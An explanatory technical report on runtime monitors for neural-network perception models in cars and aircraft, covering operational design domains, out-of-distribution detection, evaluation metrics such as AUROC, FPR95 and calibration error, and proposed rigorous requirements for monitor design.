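# Runtime monitors for perception models: rigorous design and the role of data from outside the operational design domain

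## What is a runtime monitor for a perception model, and what lies outside its domain?

A runtime monitor checks a perception model during operation and raises an alarm when the model's output is unreliable. The perception model is a neural network that turns sensor data, such as camera images or lidar scans (laser distance measurements), into statements about the world, for example where a pedestrian is in an image. Cars with automated driving functions depend on such models, and engineers are working on them for driverless trains and for landing aircraft by camera.

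Suppose a manufacturer specifies a pedestrian detector for dry roads in daylight and trains it on images taken in those conditions. Snow is outside the detector's operational design domain (ODD), the specified conditions under which a system is meant to work. When it snows, flakes streak across the image, the contrast drops, and pedestrians wear hoods and thick coats. The detector still returns an answer for every image, which may be correct or may miss a person crossing the street. If a monitor raises an alarm in time, the car can slow down, switch to a simpler and safer mode, or hand control to the driver.

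Monitors of this kind are already in use on the road, and they can fail too. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone, includes a "degradation detection system" that should recognise poor visibility and warn the driver. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a document from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, reports nine crashes in conditions such as glare, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system either did not detect the conditions or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. The defect is so far only alleged. In a July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla which conditions the system cannot recognise, and how long it takes to recognise the others and alert the driver.

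### What a perception model computes

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of detections. Each detection usually has a bounding box (a rectangle around the object), a class label such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*). Engineers choose a minimum confidence and discard detections below it, so the same network can report many objects or few depending on that threshold. Other perception models assign a single class to the whole image, or a class to every pixel.

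Inside, the network is a chain of functions, its layers. A network $f$ with $L$ layers computes

$$f(x) = f^L(f^{L-1}(\dots f^1(x)\dots)),$$

where $x$ is the input, for an image a long list of pixel values. Each layer consists of neurons. In the simplest design a neuron multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a fixed non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. A layer with 200 neurons thus turns each image into a list of 200 activations, and many monitors work on such lists.

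A classifier usually ends with the softmax function, which converts the last layer's raw outputs $z_1, \dots, z_k$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$\sigma(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If the raw outputs for pedestrian, cyclist and car are 4, 1 and 0, softmax gives 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The largest of these, 0.936, is the softmax score. It isn't a reliable probability that the answer is right, though it looks like one, because softmax only compares the known classes with each other and has no option for "none of these". When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, the average score was 91%. They also found that wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs tend to get lower scores than correct answers do. The usual baseline against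 which researchers compare other monitors is therefore one that raises an alarm when the softmax score falls below some minimum.

A detector can be wrong in four ways, which Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, list:

- It misses an object, such as the woman crossing in the snow.
- It reports a ghost object, say a pedestrian where there is only a snow-covered bin.
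- It finds the object but gives it the wrong class.
- It gets the size wrong, perhaps with a box around the legs alone because a white coat blends into the background.

Whether a predicted box counts as correct depends on a convention. Evaluators divide the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap by the total area the two cover, and they commonly require a ratio of at least 0.5. Dario and colleagues required 0.7 for aircraft landing. A stricter threshold reclassifies some correct detections as errors, so evaluators must choose a threshold before they can measure how often a model fails.

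### Why a monitor cannot simply check the answer

In much of safety engineering, a monitor can measure the quantities it has to check. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a factory robot that must not hit anyone. Its monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, which a laser measures directly.

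The same survey shows where this stops working. For example, an emergency brake might be required to stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser can detect an obstacle but cannot distinguish between the two, and a car that stopped for every obstacle would hardly be usable. No simple rule on raw pixel values identifies a pedestrian either. To check the detector's answer, the monitor would need its own reliable pedestrian detector, and if engineers had one, they would use it as the main detector. During development, people can compare the detector's answers with labels made by hand, but those labels don't exist on the road.

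So monitors have to look for signs of error indirectly. Cheng and colleagues name four routes.

**Redundant sensors.** A monitor can check the model's output against data from a second sensor. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes a system that finds the edges of the road from lidar measurements and compares them with the road area marked by a camera-based model. This approach requires another sensor that keeps working in conditions where the first one fails. Tesla, by contrast, began dropping radar in favour of cameras alone in mid-2021, according to NHTSA, and introduced its degradation detection system during that change.

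**Domain knowledge.** Some outputs cannot be true. A pedestrian who moves thirty metres between two consecutive images violates the laws of motion.

A monitor can check for **consistency over time**. If a tracked object vanishes from one image to the next, the detector has probably missed it. This check works only if the detector found the object at some point. In several of the Tesla crashes, the system lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it, and a consistency check could flag only the first kind of failure.

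A monitor can record which of the network's internal activations occur on the training data and raise an alarm when an image produces different ones.

Checks based on redundancy, domain knowledge or consistency over time could be used with any perception software. Monitoring a network's internals is specific to neural networks and needs no additional sensor. The rest of this report mainly covers internal monitoring and rule-based checks of the ODD.

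### The ODD, the training distribution and the model's scope

Such a monitor could compare an input with at least three different things, and much of the confusion in this field comes from mixing them up.

The operational design domain (ODD) is a written specification. The term comes from automated driving, and the European aviation regulator EASA has adapted it for individual machine-learning components. An ODD typically sets limits on weather, place, lighting, time of day and speed. Data recorded or generated under conditions outside those limits is out-of-domain data.

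The training distribution is the statistical distribution from which the training data came, including how often different streets, coats and lighting appear. An input unlike the training data is out-of-distribution (OOD), whether or not it lies inside the ODD. There is no exact boundary between in-distribution and OOD inputs, and different monitors can use different criteria for "unlike".

A model's scope is the set of inputs on which that model gives the right answer. All other inputs are out-of-model-scope (OMS). Two networks trained on the same data will usually have different scopes. Nobody can fully determine a model's scope, because that would require knowing the true answer for every possible input.

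A traffic-sign detector shows how the three can differ. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, gives the example of a car developed for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the model may never have learned it because it occurs in only a few training images. The model may also have failed to learn another European sign because the engineers tuned the training for the best overall score, which worsened performance on that sign. The rare sign calls for more data, and the other European sign calls for a different model or training procedure.

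Ideally, the training data would represent only the ODD. Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution as a region inside the ODD, though they point out that in theory neither set has to contain the other. For example, when they compared a public set of runway images with the ODD for a landing system, only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images (about 64%) lay inside it, and they removed the rest before training. If they had trained a model on the full set, many images outside the ODD would have resembled its training data.

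Cheng and colleagues observe that for complex systems the ODD is often incomplete on paper and exists only implicitly, in the data that engineers collected. In that case nobody can tell whether an unusual image is outside the ODD or inside it but missing from the data. The two cases call for different responses, because the system should be able to handle any image inside the ODD but was never meant to handle those outside it.

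Dario and colleagues assign a type of monitor to each set.

- An **ODD monitor** checks whether the operating conditions are within the specification. It usually applies explicit rules, often to data from other sensors. For the pedestrian detector these might be the clock, a rain sensor and the car's position on a map. Such rules are simple enough for engineers to verify.
- An **OOD monitor**, in their strict sense, examines only the input and compares it with the training data, for example by its brightness. It needs no output from the perception model.
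- An **OMS monitor** examines the model's activations or outputs for signs of an error. They hold that evaluators should judge it by whether the model was wrong, and leave aside whether the input was unusual.

The table applies all three to the pedestrian detector. Its last column assumes monitors that work perfectly.

| Image | Inside the ODD? | Like the training data? | Model correct? | Which monitor should raise an alarm? |
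|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult on a dry street at noon, detected | yes | yes | yes | none |
| Similar scene, but the detector misses the adult | yes | yes | no | OMS |
| Person in a carnival costume on a dry afternoon, detected | yes | no | yes | OOD |
| Adult in light snow, detected | no | no | yes | ODD and OOD |
| Adult in heavy snow, missed | no | no | no | all three |
| Snow scene of a kind that slipped into the training data, detected | no | yes | yes | ODD |

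Ferreira and colleagues make the central point that some OOD data are safe and some in-distribution data are dangerous. The adult at noon whom the detector misses is the troublesome case, because nothing in the weather or the look of the image indicates a problem.

These names are not standard. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) distinguishes "in-domain" from "in-distribution", but Hodge and colleagues use "OOD detection" for all of these, including detecting departures from the ODD. Dario and colleagues limit the term to unfamiliar inputs inside the ODD. They also reclassify most published "OOD detectors" as OMS monitors because these methods rely on the model's activations or outputs. An alarm from such a method could mean either that the input was unfamiliar or that the model misread an ordinary one. The reclassification seems to describe the methods correctly,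 although most of the literature still tests them on how well they detect unfamiliar inputs.

### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Inputs can differ from the training data in two main ways. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right answer stays well defined. The distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes, while the relation between inputs and labels, $p(y \mid x)$, does not. For example, a pedestrian in fog should still be labeled a pedestrian. Hodge and colleagues list causes including blurred cameras, more rain or fog than the designers expected, unbalanced training data, and a car built for US roads but imported to the UK.

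In a semantic shift, the content changes. Ferreira and colleagues mention a model trained on the Cityscapes street scenes, which have no class for dogs. When a dog crosses the road, every class the model can choose is wrong. They call this "novelty" and keep "semantic shift" for known objects with unfamiliar attributes or in odd situations, such as pedestrians in winter clothes or an overturned truck. Dario and colleagues count all of these as semantic shift, and we use the term in that wider sense below.

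The two kinds of shift need different remedies. A backup sensor or noise-reducing software may help against fog, but neither adds a class that the model lacks. Both kinds can also occur within the ODD. For example, low winter sun on a dry road falls within a "dry daylight" ODD, but a detector trained only on summer images may handle it badly.

### Misses, false alarms and how researchers score a monitor

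Most monitors compute a suspicion score for each input and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. A miss is an input that the monitor accepts but should have rejected, and a false alarm is one that it rejects but should have accepted. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

In a test, a monitor designed to detect unfamiliar inputs might score twenty ordinary daylight images 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and five snow images 4.5, 17.5, 22, 25 and 30. With the threshold at 19, the monitor accepts nineteen daylight images and raises one false alarm. It catches three snow images and misses the two with scores of 4.5 and 17.5.

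FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the monitor accepts when its threshold lets through 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. Here the monitor accepts 19 of 20 in-distribution inputs, which is 95%, and two of five OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 40%.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", does without a threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher suspicion score than a random in-distribution input, with ties counting half:

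$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S_{\text{OOD}} > S_{\text{ID}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S_{\text{OOD}} = S_{\text{ID}}).$$

The example has 5 × 20 = 100 pairs. The snow image at 4.5 outranks four daylight images, the one at 17.5 outranks seventeen, and the other three outrank all twenty. The snow image therefore ranks higher in 81 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.81. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

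Neither figure describes a monitor in service. At ten images a second, a rate Cheng and colleagues treat as realistic for driving, one false alarm in twenty images means one every two seconds on average, unless further software filters the alarms. The figures also depend on what the monitor is meant to detect. Suppose the detector had correctly found the pedestrian in the snow image with the score 4.5. Accepting that image would be a miss if the monitor should catch unfamiliar inputs, but correct if it should catch the model's errors.

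The meaning of FPR95 can depend on which class a paper treats as "positive", so readers who compare papers should check this. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) treats in-distribution inputs as positive and uses the measure defined above. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) follows the same convention. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats OOD inputs as positive. It sets the threshold so that the monitor catches 95% of the OOD inputs, then reports the share of in-distribution inputs that raise a false alarm.

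In the example, catching at least 95% of the five snow images means catching all five. The threshold has to drop below 4.5, and sixteen of the twenty daylight images then raise a false alarm. With the same scores, the monitor now has an "FPR95" of 80% instead of 40%. Its AUROC is still 0.81 because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel showed, exchanging the two classes and reversing the scores does not change it.

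The class a paper labels positive is not always the one used to set the threshold. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of benchmarks for medical images, calls OOD inputs positive but fixes the threshold at 95% of in-distribution data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) takes unusual care to define its own version of the metric and to add that other studies fix the share of OOD inputs caught.

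*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that, for object detectors, AUROC and FPR95 cannot show when a detector has ignored an unknown object altogether. Both metrics are calculated from the scores given to detections, so if the detector draws no box around a dog, the dog gets no score and affects neither metric.

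## Why must a monitor be engineered rigorously, and what should it be required to do?

AUROC and FPR95 compare monitors on a fixed set of test inputs. Before a manufacturer puts a car with a monitored pedestrian detector on the road, it has to support a claim such as "the system gives wrong answers on fewer than two in a thousand images". Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, argue that good scores do not justify such a claim. They also argue that the field lacks a rigorous way to develop, verify and validate monitors, and they propose four requirements as a start.

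### The checker carries the safety argument

Safety engineers often pair a complex component, the "doer", with a simpler "checker" that can overrule it. The pair can be safe even if the doer is too complicated to verify, as long as the checker is reliable. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, proposed such a split for self-driving cars. They thought the algorithms behind high-level autonomy would be hard to certify, but that existing software-safety methods could work if engineers separated out the simpler safety functions. In the "certified control" design of Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), the runtime monitor, the sensor hardware and the low-level controls form a small trusted base on which the safety of the whole car depends.

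A monitor for a perception model is a checker in this sense, but Cheng and colleagues point out that many of the best monitors are themselves machine-learned. Engineers cannot confirm that such a monitor is correct by reading through it, just as they cannot with the detector.

The detector and the monitor can also fail on the same image. Suppose the detector is wrong on one image in 1,000, and the monitor misses one in 100 in tests on assorted bad images. If the monitor does equally well on the detector's errors, one image in 100,000 will have an undetected error. But if both were trained on the same daylight images, the images that cause the detector to fail may also cause the monitor to fail. If the monitor misses half of the detector's errors, one image in 2,000 will have an undetected error, fifty times as many.

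Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure and defend against it with diversity, meaning components that differ in design or data. *GURU* (2026), which describes an AI system for automating engineering work and operations, warns of the same problem in learned checkers trained on related data. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists common causes among the "defeaters" of a monitor design, meaning ways the safety argument for it can fail. It also lists an insufficiently validated confidence measure, for which it suggests independent review.

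Monitors that read the network's activations inherently share a cause of failure with the network. If the network produces the same activations for a pedestrian in a white coat and an empty snowbank, no monitor of those activations can tell the two scenes apart.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the monitor needs even more engineering rigour than other learned components. How far that holds depends on the safety case, which Hodge and colleagues describe as the documented evidence and chain of arguments that developers must get approved before deployment. If a manufacturer can show that the detector is good enough alone, adding a mediocre monitor does little harm beyond false alarms. The manufacturer cannot show this for snow, because it never designed the detector for snow, so the safety argument for those conditions depends entirely on the monitor.

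### Why a low calibration error is not a safety claim

The score that Cheng and colleagues single out for criticism is expected calibration error (ECE). A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are correct. To compute ECE, evaluators sort $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, often ten or fifteen. In each bin $B_m$ they compare the share of correct answers with the average confidence, and then they average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

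$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a classifier classifies 100 images with confidence 0.95 and gets 85 right, and another 100 with confidence 0.65 and gets 70 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is their average, 0.075.

A model can have a perfect ECE of 0 at any error rate. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives an example with ten pictures of seven cats, two dogs and a toad. A model that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 has an ECE of 0 but is wrong on three of them. Because every picture gets the same confidence, a monitor that rejects predictions below a minimum confidence would reject all ten or none. *JUCAL* (2026) raises the same objection in the context of safety, noting that one can reduce ECE to zero without changing a model's accuracy while discarding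 all information about which individual inputs are doubtful. According to *Calibration in One Go* (2026), a trivial predictor that always outputs the mean confidence can even beat established recalibration methods on standard calibration metrics.

The number changes with the choice of bins, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that it also falls as the test set grows, even if the model's calibration stays the same.

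A safe model can also have a high ECE. If a model is right on 9,999 of 10,000 images but always reports confidence 0.6, its ECE is about 0.4, while its error rate of 0.01% may be far below the target. Engineers who fixed the calibration would be doing work that the safety claim does not require, which Cheng and colleagues call over-engineering.

Calibration is still useful. A very high ECE indicates that something is wrong with the confidence scores, and well-calibrated scores can help engineers choose a threshold. But ECE should not be treated as evidence of safety, and neither should AUROC, which does not determine which inputs the monitor will accept.

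### The four requirements

Cheng and colleagues start from exactly that set. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that the monitor accepts, $O$ the set of inputs inside the ODD (they say "human-specified operational domain"), and $C$ the set of inputs on which the model is certain of its answer. Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest error rate that the safety goal tolerates. Their requirements are then:

1. The monitor accepts only inputs inside the ODD: $A \subseteq O$.
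2. If the system is uncertain and reports "uncertain", that counts as a correct output.
3. If the system is certain, its error rate is below the limit: $P(\text{error} \mid C) < \varepsilon$.
4. The monitor raises an alarm whenever the model is uncertain, so it accepts only inputs on which the model is certain: $A \subseteq C$.

Requirements 2 and 3 concern the whole system and together give the overall safety goal. Suppose the limit is 0.2% and the system processes 10,000 images. It is certain on 8,000 of them and wrong on 8 of those, a rate of 0.1%. It reports "uncertain" on the other 2,000, which all count as correct. Overall, it makes 8 errors in 10,000 images, or 0.08%.

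This reasoning assumes that the system can detect when it is uncertain. A softmax score does not reliably indicate uncertainty. A monitor that only looks for unfamiliar inputs can also miss uncertain cases, because a model can be uncertain about an image that closely resembles its training data. Requirement 4 therefore requires the monitor to detect every uncertain case.

The ODD $O$ and the region of certainty $C$ need not be related. A confident detection in light snow lies inside $C$ but outside $O$, and an uncertain one in deep shade on a dry afternoon lies inside $O$ but outside $C$. The monitor should raise an alarm for both, and engineers can test $A \subseteq O$ and $A \subseteq C$ separately. Cheng and colleagues add that a monitor need not output a measure of uncertainty, as long as its boundary is in the right place.

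Counting "uncertain" as correct is reasonable only if the car can respond safely to that report. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* that an unnecessary fallback or disengagement in dense traffic is itself a hazard.

### Measuring certainty with perturbed inputs

To test whether a monitor accepts only inputs on which the model is certain, engineers need a measure of certainty that does not rely on the model's own confidence. Cheng and colleagues propose checking whether the model is correct on a test input $x$ and then running it again on slightly altered copies, $x + \delta$, where $\delta$ is a random perturbation no larger than a chosen limit $\Delta$. For an image, that means adding a little noise to the pixel values. Engineers might call a pedestrian detector certain if it still finds the pedestrian in 98 of 100 noisy copies,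 and uncertain if it does so in only 60. The idea is related to randomized smoothing, a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to change a model's answer.

Engineers can test the monitor without knowing the whole boundary of $C$. They draw a sample of test inputs, classify each as certain or uncertain, and look for uncertain ones that the monitor accepts. A hundred runs per image would take a lot of computation in a car that processes ten images a second, but it's feasible in a laboratory.

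The result depends on $\Delta$, since nearly every input counts as certain when the perturbations are tiny and hardly any does when they are large. Pixel noise also covers only one kind of change, so it misses changes such as a hood on the pedestrian or fog on the road.

More seriously, a model can be stable and wrong. If the detector misses a woman in a white coat, it may well miss her in all 100 copies. The effect on the requirements depends on whether "certain" includes "correct". If stability alone is enough, her image belongs to $C$ and a monitor may accept it without violating requirement 4. If the model also has to be correct, $C$ contains no errors and requirement 3 is satisfied automatically. But then, under requirement 4, the monitor must reject every error, which nobody can expect of a real monitor. Engineers would have to replace the strict inclusion with a tolerated rate of violations.

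### What the requirements leave out

A monitor that always raises an alarm accepts nothing. Its set $A$ is empty, and the empty set lies inside every other set, so this useless monitor satisfies both $A \subseteq O$ and $A \subseteq C$. The requirements need a counterweight, such as a limit $\delta_{\text{FA}}$ on false alarms:

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{input in } O,\ \text{model correct}) \le \delta_{\text{FA}}.$$

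*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) also requires that a corrected system interfere as little as possible with normal driving, which rules out trivial solutions such as a car that always brakes, though it concedes that interference is not straightforward to measure. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) likewise holds that a monitor should ideally intervene only when necessary.

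The false-alarm limit covers only inputs in $O$, because a limit that also counted alarms outside $O$ would conflict with requirement 1. In the aircraft-landing experiment of Dario and colleagues, images that the ODD monitor alone rejected and on which the runway detector was correct made up 15.9% of the test set. The aircraft was outside the specified approach cone in all of them, so the monitor must raise those alarms under requirement 1.

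The other gap concerns error rates. A low rate on a large set does not carry over to a smaller set inside it. In the example above, the model was certain on 8,000 images and wrong on 8. Now suppose the monitor accepts only 2,000 of the 8,000 and all 8 errors are among them. The monitor satisfies requirement 4, yet the error rate on accepted images is 0.4%, twice the limit of 0.2%. In general, if $A$ lies inside $C$,

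$$P(\text{error} \mid A) \le P(\text{error} \mid C) \cdot \frac{P(C)}{P(A)},$$

so the more certain inputs a monitor rejects, the weaker the guarantee becomes for the rest.

The same eight errors reach the car with or without the monitor, so the monitor would not affect a safety target stated per hour of driving. But the claim that the system is rarely wrong when it raises no alarm does not hold. The example is plausible for a monitor that only checks for unfamiliar images, since it would accept the ordinary noon scene with the missed adult.

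Cheng and colleagues also suggest a more direct test that closes this gap. Engineers fix the monitor's threshold, run the model and the monitor on labelled images from inside the ODD, discard every image that triggers an alarm, and count the errors among the rest. In the example, they would find 8 errors in 2,000 accepted images and conclude that the system fails. They no longer need to define certainty, but they need enough images for a statistical test and have to repeat the measurement whenever they change the threshold or retrain the model.

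Dario and colleagues' published figures allow this calculation for real monitors. Their runway detector was wrong on 20.2% of test images. The ODD, OOD and OMS monitors together caught 48% of the errors but also rejected 39% of the correct outputs. The detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that all three accepted, so an accepted output was only slightly more trustworthy than one from the detector without monitors.

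A directly measured rate still holds only for the mix of conditions in the test set. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Testing it on 900 cats and 100 dogs gives an accuracy of 94%, reversing the numbers gives 86%, and using the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany gives 90.7%. Wiesbrock proposes describing the ODD as a structured catalogue of conditions, each with its probability of occurring, so that testers can draw a representative sample. He demonstrates this for automatic trains. A plain list of permitted conditions would not be enough, because dusk and noon may both be inside the ODD but occur at very different rates.

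### Boundaries that an image does not show

Requirement 1 can be met only if someone can specify where the ODD ends and the monitor can detect that boundary. Cheng and colleagues give the example of an ODD that covers only Munich. A standard machine-learned monitor is unlikely to tell a street in Munich from one in another German city. If it accepts both, it violates requirement 1, and if it rejects both, it raises false alarms throughout Munich. More training would not help much where the streets look alike.

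They advise specifying the ODD through attributes that are visible in the image, such as weather conditions or features of pedestrians. Another solution is to use a different sensor, such as a satellite positioning receiver, which can easily establish whether a car is in Munich. The better choice depends on why the manufacturer chose Munich. If the operating permit covers only that city, the monitor should check position. If the manufacturer chose it because the training images came from there, the concern is anything that looks different from those images, and a position check would miss unfamiliar road works inside the city.

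Dario and colleagues designed an ODD monitor for aircraft landing. They assume that satellite positioning and inertial sensors supply the aircraft's position and attitude, and the monitor checks six values against fixed ranges, such as a roll angle between −10 and 10 degrees. Their ODD also requires clear daylight and no fog or rain, but the monitor could not check these conditions because the simulated images came without weather data.

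A camera might reveal weather and road conditions. Ünal and colleagues, some of them at Volkswagen, tested whether general vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could act as "ODD sensors" without special training. They collected ten images for each of 232 concepts, such as road markings, signs and types of precipitation. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognised the right concept in 73% of the images, and GPT-4o did so in 72%. The best result on the twelve weather concepts was 77%. The researchers judge this accuracy insufficient for an on-board ODD sensor but useful for auditing routes in advance, when people can correct mistakes. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well do better. Picking one of 232 fine-grained labels is also harder than recognising snow. On a street-scene data set with fewer and coarser categories, the same Gemini model found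 97.7% of the labelled elements, though 29% of its detections were wrong.

Gaps in the written ODD are another problem. Suppose it does not mention hail. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two ways of reading such a gap in OpenODD, a standard format for writing ODDs. In restrictive mode anything unspecified is outside the ODD, and in permissive mode it is inside. A monitor that accepts hail could therefore violate requirement 1 in restrictive mode but satisfy it in permissive mode. In their tutorial on runtime monitoring, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan treat an incomplete written ODD as too wide, so a monitor can comply with it and still accept conditions that nobody intended.

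### Deriving the ODD from data

If experts cannot write down the full ODD, engineers might reconstruct it from recordings. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, developed a method for this at the German Aerospace Center. Each recorded operating state is a point whose coordinates are quantities such as altitude and speed. Around each point $x_i$ they place a bell-shaped function $\alpha_i$, which is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine these into a single affinity:

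$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr).$$

A new state with affinities of 0.5 and 0.4 to two recorded states, and none to the others, gets an overall affinity of $1 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.7$. It counts as inside the ODD if this affinity reaches a threshold. The designers set the threshold on held-out recordings so that only a chosen share of valid states, say 10%, falls outside. If they also have examples from outside the ODD, they narrow the nearest bell curves until the affinity at each of those examples is very low.

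Christensen and colleagues tried their method on data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system and declared one region of operating states to be outside the ODD. A simple alternative, the convex hull (the tightest shape without dents around all recorded points), wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points from that region, while their method accepted 4.2%. After they added points from the region as examples of what to exclude, their method accepted 0.55%. The out-of-domain data clearly helped, but the added points and the test points came from the same region. They say the adjustment gives no guarantee for unsafe regions without examples.

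The derived ODD was also conservative. For the vertical part of the system, it included only 59% of the test states that belonged to the known ODD, and for the horizontal part only 46%, largely because the recordings did not cover the rest.

More fundamentally, recordings show where data are dense but do not establish which conditions are safe. The derived ODD includes dangerous conditions that occur in the recordings and excludes harmless ones that do not. If engineers derive the ODD from the same data they used to train the model, requirement 1 amounts to staying close to the training data. Christensen and colleagues therefore present the result as one piece of evidence within a larger safety case and as a supplement to expert knowledge. The method also takes a handful of measured quantities as input, so it does not solve the problem of extracting them from a camera image.

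The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes an approach in which engineers run the trained system in a simulator and learn a decision tree that detects when its behaviour differs from what is expected. If they find a counterexample in testing, they run more simulations. The quality of the resulting boundary depends on the simulator.

### Three shortcomings in how researchers design monitors

The tutorial ends with the same complaint as the paper on requirements, that nobody has a rigorous approach to designing these monitors. It identifies three areas in which current practice falls short:

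- **Data collection.** Researchers often choose OOD examples for convenience. The tutorial offers its own demonstration as a bad example: for a classifier of handwritten digits, the only OOD inputs are pictures of clothing. A monitor that separates shirts from digits may still fail on a smudged digit or a letter.
- **Assumptions.** Some monitors assume that a neuron's activations follow a normal distribution, in which 99.7% of values lie within three standard deviations of the mean. Real activations need not do so, and the tutorial recommends Chebyshev's inequality, a more cautious bound that holds for any distribution with a finite variance.
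- **Decision boundaries.** A monitor that sets limits for each neuron separately ignores how neurons vary together. Suppose two neurons both range from 0 to 10 on the training data but always rise and fall in step. An input that produces 9 in one and 1 in the other passes both checks, although no training image ever produced such a pair. The tutorial calls for boundaries that take the joint distribution into account, and for better statistical methods to estimate it.

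## How do monitors built only from in-domain data draw their boundary?

Engineers who build a monitor only from in-domain data have no examples of what it should reject. They can measure where the in-domain examples lie, but they have to assume where the acceptable region ends. In practice, the in-domain data are the images used to train the perception model, so these monitors test whether an input resembles the training data rather than directly testing whether it lies inside the ODD.

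Cheng and colleagues describe two research traditions in their tutorial. Machine-learning researchers usually compute a score for each input and choose a threshold. Researchers in formal methods, the field that proves properties of software mathematically, enclose all the training data in a set, and the monitor raises an alarm for any input outside it.

### Scores from the network's outputs

The simplest score is the softmax score, the largest of the softmax probabilities. Cheng and colleagues show its weakness by giving 10,000 pictures of clothing to a classifier trained only on digits. Every answer was wrong, yet the softmax score was at least 0.95 for about 4,000 of the pictures, so a monitor with its threshold at 0.95 would have accepted them.

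*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) plots the softmax outputs of a classifier trained on three kinds of clothing. When the classifier was given a fourth kind, most outputs were still close to full confidence in one class or split between two. Training rewards confident outputs on known classes but does nothing to lower confidence on unknown ones.

One remedy is to divide the raw outputs $z_i$ by a number $T > 1$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

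$$S(x; T) = \max_i \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

With raw outputs of 4, 1 and 0, the score falls from 0.94 at $T = 1$ to 0.61 at $T = 3$. Raising the temperature helps if the score falls further for unfamiliar inputs. In the clothing demonstration, a temperature of 3 and a threshold of 0.6 rejected much of the clothing while still accepting the digits.

Temperature helps because it changes how the score ranks inputs. At $T = 1$, a confident score depends mostly on the gap between the largest output and the second largest, while at a very high temperature it depends on the gap between the largest output and the average of all outputs. With only two classes the ranking never changes, so changing the temperature has the same effect as changing the threshold.

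ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, combines temperature with a small change to the image. It calculates how the score would respond to each pixel, shifts every pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, and runs the network again on the result:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \log S(x; T)\bigr).$$

ODIN slightly perturbs each image to raise the network's confidence score, the opposite of what an adversarial attack does. The score tends to rise more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which makes the two easier to separate. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ODIN cut FPR95 (the share of unfamiliar images accepted when 95% of familiar ones are accepted) from 34.7% to 4.3% on one set of unfamiliar images. For the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, FPR95 fell from 82.2%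 to 44.3% on a similar set.

The original ODIN is not built only from in-domain data, because Liang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ using 1,000 images held out from each set of unfamiliar images. They report that the choice of tuning images seems to matter little, but they always used some unfamiliar ones. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) changed the search for $\varepsilon$ so that it no longer needs unfamiliar images.

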